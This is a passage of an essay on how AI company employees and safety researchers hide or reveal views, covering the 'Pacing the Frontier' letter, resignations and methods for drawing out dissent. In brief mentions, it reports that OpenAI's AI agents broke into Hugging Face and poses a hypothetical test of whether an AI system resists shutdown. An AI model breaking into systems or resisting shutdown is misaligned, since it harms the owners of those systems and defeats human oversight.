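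Soares called the letter "softpedaling". He suspected that the public would take its reference to "emerging risks" to mean incidents like AI systems breaking out of test environments, while signatories could privately take it to mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible and thought this was right, because a franker letter would have attracted fewer signatures. However, the ambiguity makes a signature a poor guide to what the signatory privately believes.

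### Anonymity and signing rates by company

The archived list gives an employer for each signatory, including the 267 who withheld their names. The last column of the table shows Andrew Trask's estimates, as reported by Mowshowitz. Trask divided signature counts from slightly later by the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Estimated share of staff who signed |
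|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 17.6% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35.1% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 17.7% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 16.7% | no estimate |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 23.5% | about 4% at the first three |

Trask's figure for Google is probably too high for Google DeepMind alone. He seems to have used DeepMind's headcount, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. None of the rates measures support for the letter, since some employees who agreed with it may not have heard about it in time to sign.

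Google's signatories were more likely to withhold their names than signatories from outside Google, 21% of whom did so. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. A lack of official backing may explain the difference. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter, but mentioned no endorsement from Google.

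Meta doesn't fit that explanation. On the day the letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Yet Meta's signatories were half as likely as Google's to sign anonymously. Meta's chief scientist had signed, which may have reassured them.

It's also possible that nervous employees at Meta didn't sign at all. Suppose 100 people at a company support a letter. If they are slightly uneasy about how the company will react, 70 might sign by name and 30 anonymously. If they are frightened, 10 might sign by name, 2 might sign anonymously and 88 might not sign. The share of anonymous signatures would fall from 30% to 17%, even though employees were more afraid. For the same reason, OpenAI's low share of anonymous signatures doesn't show that its staff felt safer than Anthropic's.

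People withhold their names for other reasons too, such as avoiding harassment or journalists. But an anonymous signature is useful evidence of sincerity, because the signatory gets no public credit for it. Some named signatories were also outspoken. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, commented that the company might be contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

### Why so many people signed

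A supporter of the threshold model could argue that the letter made public support that had existed for years. AE Studio's survey found in 2024 that most alignment researchers favoured pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. This is some evidence of earlier support, although the survey drew mainly on forum readers. The letter also surprised well-informed people. Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic about how the world would handle AI, largely because of the letter, so he had probably underestimated how many company employees would support such a request.

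Events after publication fit this explanation less well. If thousands of supporters had been waiting for others to go first, more than a thousand signatures, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should have prompted many of them to sign. The total rose only to 1,324 in the count Willison gave on his blog soon afterwards. The 190 new signatories are less than 1% of the roughly 26,000 staff in Trask's estimate.

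The model could still be right if people had watched one another sign while the letter circulated privately. The organisers could check this if they recorded when each person signed and who could see the list at each stage. A surge in signatures after a respected colleague signed would suggest that people were waiting for each other, although it could also mean that the colleague had told them about the letter.

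Recent events may also have changed people's opinions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several:

- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.
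- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The 70 comments give little evidence that the break-in was the main reason for supporting the letter, though it had become public only a week earlier. Hardly any mention it, apart from one by Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta. More of them mention how quickly AI is advancing, and some describe changes in the writer's own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written code himself a year earlier, but now gave Claude high-level instructions while it ran his experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models did more of that work every month.

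Geoff Penington of OpenAI came closest to describing a change of mind. He used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder. Such remarks suggest that opinions had been shifting for months. But they come from only about 6% of signatories, and people who had long kept a view quiet might not want to admit it in a comment next to their employer's name.

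The mildness of the request probably explains more of the signatures than either hidden support or the events of that summer. Suppose 1,000 employees have views spread evenly from 0 (never slow down) to 10 (stop now), and each signs any letter at or below their own number. A letter at 8 would get about 200 signatures and a letter at 2 about 800, even if nobody changed their mind or became braver between the two.

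An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called the letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable" but remained opposed to stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Neither was supporting a ban, so neither needed the support of many colleagues to feel comfortable with one.

Executives' support made signing even safer, since staff who knew of it could reasonably expect no penalty. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and Amodei signed along with several other Anthropic co-founders. All three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had signed by name, but so had about 270 of their colleagues.

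Executives' support could also have led people to sign a letter they didn't believe in. About 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed by the first evening, so any such pressure was weak or easy to resist. Outside critics suspected instead that the companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, rejected that charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. His acquaintances may not be typical, and his assurance is more relevant to ordinary engineers than to executives who set company strategy.

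Asking the 2025 question again would be a better test of hidden support. If hundreds of employees now said publicly that they would rather all the companies stopped, the mildness of the request could no longer explain their support. They might still have changed their minds recently, and ruling that out would require a record of their private views in 2025.

### What common knowledge could change

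John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This reason doesn't depend on anyone having hidden a view. Jeff Klingner of Google similarly thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies all saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

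Suppose two companies would each gain 10 if both slowed down. A company that raced would gain 6 whatever the other did, and one that slowed down alone would gain nothing. Each would then slow down only if it thought the other was more than 60% likely to do the same. If both put that chance at 50%, both would race, even though both would prefer to slow down together. If new evidence raised their estimates to 70%, both would slow down without any change in what they wanted.

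The evidence has to be public. If a journalist privately told each company what the other wanted, each would still wonder whether the other had heard. A letter removes that doubt if each company has read it and knows the other has too.

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and if so, common knowledge wouldn't be enough. Suppose a company that raced while its rival slowed down would gain 12 instead of 6. Each company would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, so it would race even if it knew that the other would prefer for both to slow down. They would need an agreement that someone could check and enforce, and the signatories were asking for help developing the tools for one.

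The letter is also better evidence about employees than about the people who decide what companies do. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had both publicly supported being able to slow down, but neither signed on the first day. Zuckerberg was openly hostile to tight control of AI. A rival would learn more about whether Meta would honour an agreement from his remarks than from 62 signatures.

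### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after the letter, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he did not dismiss the companies' safety work as fake but thought it was inadequate given the pressure to compete. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

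Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and others really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

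Hubinger's reply mostly drew attention to beliefs that people at Anthropic had already expressed, though a newcomer to the subject could have read it as a senior employee finally admitting what his company had concealed. In the LessWrong debate a year earlier, Soares had named Hubinger as someone who could apparently call for a stop and go on working at Anthropic. In 2023, Amodei had also publicly put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%.

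His remark about the lack of a plan is more interesting, because it concerns his employer's performance. An employee can call AI dangerous without embarrassing a company that says the same, but it's harder to tell the public that the company isn't clearly on track to solve the problem. Even so, showing that he had been hiding this view would require an earlier statement in which he sounded more confident than he was.

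Coxon is a better candidate for preference falsification. He had signed Pacing the Frontier by name, but that committed him only to preparing for a slowdown. He made his much harsher accusation when he resigned. As with David Robinson, the timing can't show whether he had been hiding that opinion or had only recently formed it.

The reaction to Hubinger's post shows how a long-held belief can have new effects once it is widely known. Readers of a specialist forum may have known for years that he was alarmed, but a politician who knew couldn't assume that voters or other politicians knew too. After the press reported his estimate, she could mention it in a speech without explaining who he was or persuading anyone that he had said it. Public debate could therefore change quickly after such a post, even if every researcher involved had been saying the same thing all along.

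## Methods for drawing out independent and dissenting views

Open letters and resignations show what people will say after months or years of hearing one another's views. Other methods record people's views before colleagues can influence them, make dissent safer, or assign someone to test the group's shared beliefs. A method that keeps people from copying one another may not reduce their fear of speaking out, so a group choosing a method needs some idea of which problem it has.

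### Estimates before discussion

The easiest way to guard against copying is to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what changes when people see one another's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times, earning money for each answer close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, all 12 answers or nothing, depending on the question.

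Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but their combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate, and the truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. The students still became more confident. People seem to grow surer when others agree with them, even if the agreement comes from copying, which may help explain the overconfidence that a rational cascade can't.

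The squared error of an average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Suppose three forecasters expect an AI milestone in 2031, 2035 and 2045, and it arrives in 2034. Their average, 2037, is three years late. If they had talked first and changed their estimates to 2036, 2037 and 2038, those would still average 2037.

| | Before talking | After talking |
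|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of individuals | 43.7 | 9.7 |
| Variance of estimates | 34.7 | 0.7 |
| Squared error of the average | 9 | 9 |

The typical forecaster has become more accurate, but an outsider is worse off, because the range of the second three dates no longer includes 2034, and a policymaker who saw only those dates would not prepare for that year.

Talking can also improve a group's average estimate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment that Becker published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone, and the rest joined networks of 40. In some networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in others one highly connected person was at the centre.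 People in the networks saw their neighbours' average estimate and could revise their own twice.

In the networks without a centre, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, the error of the group's average fell by 10%, and the average individual's error fell by 23%. People with good first estimates changed them less, which moved the others' estimates towards the truth. In the centralised networks, the group improved if the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and got worse otherwise. Becker also calculated that the Zurich experiment had been too small to detect the improvement his model predicted.

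The AI safety community probably resembles the centralised networks more, at least on timelines, since many people have taken their dates from a few forecasters. But decentralising a group isn't always an improvement. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that no structure was best in every situation. Centralised groups tended to do better when a few guesses were far too high. Such guesses distort a simple average, and the person at the centre is unlikely to have made one.

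In the Zurich experiment, the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, while the median was 170 and the true figure was 198. A few high guesses had raised the average. AI timelines are skewed in the same direction, because a forecast can be a century away but can't be in the past. A group that collects forecasts before a meeting should therefore look at the median and the full range. It should also ask its most influential member to speak last.

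### Reporting an independent impression as well as a final view

Writing down estimates in advance doesn't help much if people have already copied their numbers from others. In October 2022, the forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* asked people to say where their numbers came from. The post raised the suspicion that everyone was treating other people's timelines as independent when they might all come from about ten people. For example, someone could say that she had spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's framework, that she deferred to Cotra, or that she had no view and didn't know whom to trust.

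Suppose five researchers have independent impressions of 2030, 2034, 2038, 2042 and 2046. Each year they publish a final view, moving halfway from their previous date towards the group's average. Their impressions span 16 years, but their published dates span 8 years, then 4, then 2, then 1, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If they also keep publishing their independent impressions, a newcomer can still see the 16 years of disagreement.

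In 2019, two LessWrong members posted a series of questions about information cascades and offered a prize of about $800 for useful work. They asked how common cascades are in research communities, how much harm they do, what has worked against them, and how to model them when people state numbers instead of making yes-or-no choices. One of them paid his share of the prize through a forecasting platform intended partly to help the AI safety and policy communities avoid cascades.

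One participant gave the example of a forecaster whose own model gives a probability of 25% and who weights it equally with a consensus of 90%. In the participant's view, she should report both figures along with her final answer of 57.5%, so that readers can use the 25% without counting the consensus twice.

The same participant recommended a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which people never send evidence back to the person who supplied it. Suppose Ana's evidence triples the odds of a claim and Ben's doubles them, so together they should multiply the odds by 6. Ana tells Ben her result. If he replies with the combined figure of 6 and she multiplies it by her own 3, she gets 18. Under Pearl's method, Ben tells her only his own factor of 2. The method is exact only if information can't travel in a circle. In a field where everyone reads the same forums, Ana's evidence may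 come back to her through a third person, and she may not recognise it.

Double counting may be less common than the organisers feared. As this participant pointed out, averages of many forecasts often become more accurate when analysts push them further from 50%. If forecasters had counted the same evidence several times, their average would usually be too extreme already. This finding is reassuring about forecasting tournaments, where people soon find out whether they were right, but less so about forecasts of a catastrophe decades away.

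There is little evidence on whether reporting deference works. One reader of the 2022 post had tried asking people whom they deferred to, but mostly got no answer. In 2018, the same reader heard more than a dozen people say that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. They had heard it from clever people they trusted, and the reader traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right, but the dozen people's agreement added almost no evidence beyond his own opinion.

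Honest people may also misreport their independent impressions, because a date they took from a colleague can feel like their own. Another reader warned that when someone gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may think they are judging the reasons when they are really trusting the person. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments.

### Anonymous signatures, secret polls and conditional pledges

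Verified anonymous signatures can help researchers who know what they think but are afraid to say it. Pacing the Frontier listed its anonymous signatories by employer. If organisers check that each signatory works at the company listed, readers can trust the count from each company without knowing who signed.

Becker cites a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard that supports this approach. People conformed significantly less when they exchanged opinions anonymously than when they could see one another. They still conformed somewhat, presumably because some thought the others knew better, so anonymity seems to reduce the fear of disagreeing more than it reduces copying.

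Signatories must trust the organiser to keep their names secret. A cryptographic method called a ring signature removes the need for this trust by proving that someone in a listed group signed, without revealing who. It protects people better in a group of 500 than in a group of five, where an employer might guess who signed.

A secret poll can reach people who would never sign anything. If a team of 40 votes on a plan and sees that 30 members doubt it, they can't easily keep believing that doubt is rare. List experiments can protect respondents further, and Prelec's scoring method can reward honest answers. But a poll doesn't reveal anyone's reasons, and in a team of four, a 3 to 1 vote may be enough to identify the dissenter.

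A conditional pledge helps people who will speak only if others do. Each person signs a statement that stays secret unless it reaches a minimum number of signatures. Suppose ten researchers doubt a plan, and the number of others each needs to see speak before joining them is 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Without a pledge, only the first speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. With a minimum of three signatures, anyone who signs knows that her name will be published only alongside at least two others. The three researchers who need two or fewer others therefore sign, and the other seven join one by one once the statement is public.

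The last column of the table shows what happens if the researcher with threshold 3 turns out to support the plan.

| Minimum signatures | All ten doubt the plan | The researcher with threshold 3 supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One signs, nothing published | One signs, nothing published |
| 3 | Three sign, then the other seven join | Three sign, nobody else joins |
| 5 | Five sign, then the other five join | Four sign, nothing published |
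| 10 | All ten sign | Nine sign, nothing published |

A high minimum means each person signs alongside more people, but a single missing supporter can prevent publication. To avoid guessing the right number, organisers could let people name their own minimums, then publish the names of the largest group whose minimums are all met. That group would have ten people in the middle column and three in the last.

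AI company employees who want a ban on AGI could sign a pledge that stays secret unless it reaches 200 signatures. In 2025 Neel Nanda doubted that more than 50 would publicly ask for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down. The pledge would let them find out whether he was wrong without exposing the signatories if there were only a few. But if it failed, supporters might conclude that hardly anyone agreed with them, even if many others did but had not heard of the pledge or had not trusted the organiser.

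This reasoning depends on the threshold model, and there seem to be no controlled tests of conditional pledges among researchers. A pledge also does little to protect people from a penalty that stays the same no matter how many people speak, such as one in an employment contract.

### Whistleblower protection in law

Legal protection can reduce such a penalty. In the earlier example, a researcher who faced a fixed penalty of 10 waited until 80% of her colleagues had spoken. If a law halved the penalty she expected, her threshold would fall to 55%.

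American law currently protects AI staff unevenly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who advocate stronger protection, explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal laws for private-sector workers generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing. The Right to Warn signatories had complained about the same gap.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

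The bill was still in its first Senate committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

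A California law, SB 53, has protected warnings about catastrophic risks since January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues describe these as risks involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The law covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while doing other work may not qualify. The protections also may not last, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

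Even under the federal proposal, an employee would have a lot to lose. Double back pay covers her lost wages on average only if she has at least a 50% chance of winning, not counting legal costs and lost shares. Retaliation can be very hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

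The bill would also miss much of the dissent that matters to AI safety. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which is neither his boss nor part of the government. The bill also isn't meant for a researcher who considers her team's strategy hopeless or a grantee who criticises a funder.

In the meantime, employees depend partly on political pressure. Twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their request gives employees no protection they could enforce in court.

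### Working with opponents

Even if nobody in a group is afraid to dissent, the group can still be wrong because everyone who disagreed stayed away. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a question work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) summarises a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

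The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. For example, Ines, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Otto, who puts it at 1%, might consider whether an AI system will resist being shut down in a realistic test by 2030.

| | Ines | Otto | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that a system resists | 80% | 10% | |
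| Estimate if one does | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Estimate if none does | 12% | 0% | 12 points |

Either result would narrow the gap, because each would surprise a different side. The real participants found no question nearly as useful. One of their best would narrow their gap of roughly 20 points by only about one point on average. Most of their disagreement was therefore about things that events before 2030 were unlikely to settle.

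They agreed more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. A reader who saw only the figures for 2100 could wrongly conclude that the sceptics considered AI harmless.

People often change their minds only a little in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. These are self-reports, and some scholars may not have wanted to admit losing an argument.

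An adversarial collaboration can be valuable even if nobody changes their mind, because it records what each side expected. AI has advanced faster than most superforecasters predicted, so someone could now check whether participants in past collaborations have revised their estimates as they said they would. A sceptic who had promised to become more worried after a certain result, but did not, would have to explain why.

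### Making criticism part of the job

Navaie's July 2026 code of research norms would make criticism routine. Under its eight principles, researchers would publish their methods and failures, match their claims to their evidence, and keep a list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Institutions would also reward people who find flaws. A critic whose job is to attack a result has less reason to worry about seeming disloyal, and her tests can produce evidence the original team didn't have.

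The code's requirements increase with the stakes. Researchers exploring an early idea need only label their guesses, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles, with an exception for dangerous information. To discourage superficial compliance, the code includes spot audits and a lottery that selects claims for independent checking.

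Navaie also tested a scoring system for the principles on eight alignment papers. Agreement between scorers was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests people can apply the principles fairly consistently, but not that following them makes research more reliable. A laboratory that adopts the code before others also faces a disadvantage, because it takes on extra work that its rivals avoid.

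The code suits experiments better than strategy, because nobody can rerun a forecast for 2035. A hostile reviewer can still look for the forecast's hidden assumptions.

### What these methods cost

Anonymity makes people less accountable. Readers can't ask an anonymous critic for details, check her expertise or learn whether she has a grudge. Navaie's code requires the people who decide to withhold dangerous information to sign their names, because a public record gives them a reason to decide carefully. It makes sense to protect a junior employee who reports a problem while requiring senior people to sign their decisions.

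Independent work also duplicates effort. In the earlier example of researchers who are each right 70% of the time, a vote among eleven who judged separately was right about 92% of the time. If each needs a month to judge an agenda, that accuracy takes eleven months of work in total. That may be worthwhile before a funder commits $100 million, but it would make no sense before a two-week experiment.

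Rewarding disagreement can create a new kind of conformity, in which people voice doubts they don't have. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers doubt a plan, and a prize for criticism attracts all 10 plus 20 others who invent objections. Only a third of the critics then mean what they say, so readers have less reason to take any of them seriously. Funders' prizes for criticism carry this risk. Paying people for accuracy, as the Zurich experiment did, avoids it, but only for questions whose answers someone will eventually know.

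Members of a group can also conform by rejecting the same people. One reader, in the discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, called this "anti-deference". For example, if the AI sceptic Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, members may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. They would feel independent of him even though his opinion had influenced theirs.

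Independent judgement is also dangerous when anyone can act on it alone. Suppose ten laboratories each discover a technique that would do serious harm if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one will publish is 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* argues that sufficiently rational people can manage this problem even without talking to one another. Before publishing, a researcher would ask why the other nine laboratories might have kept the technique secret, and allow for the possibility that hers is the one that is mistaken.
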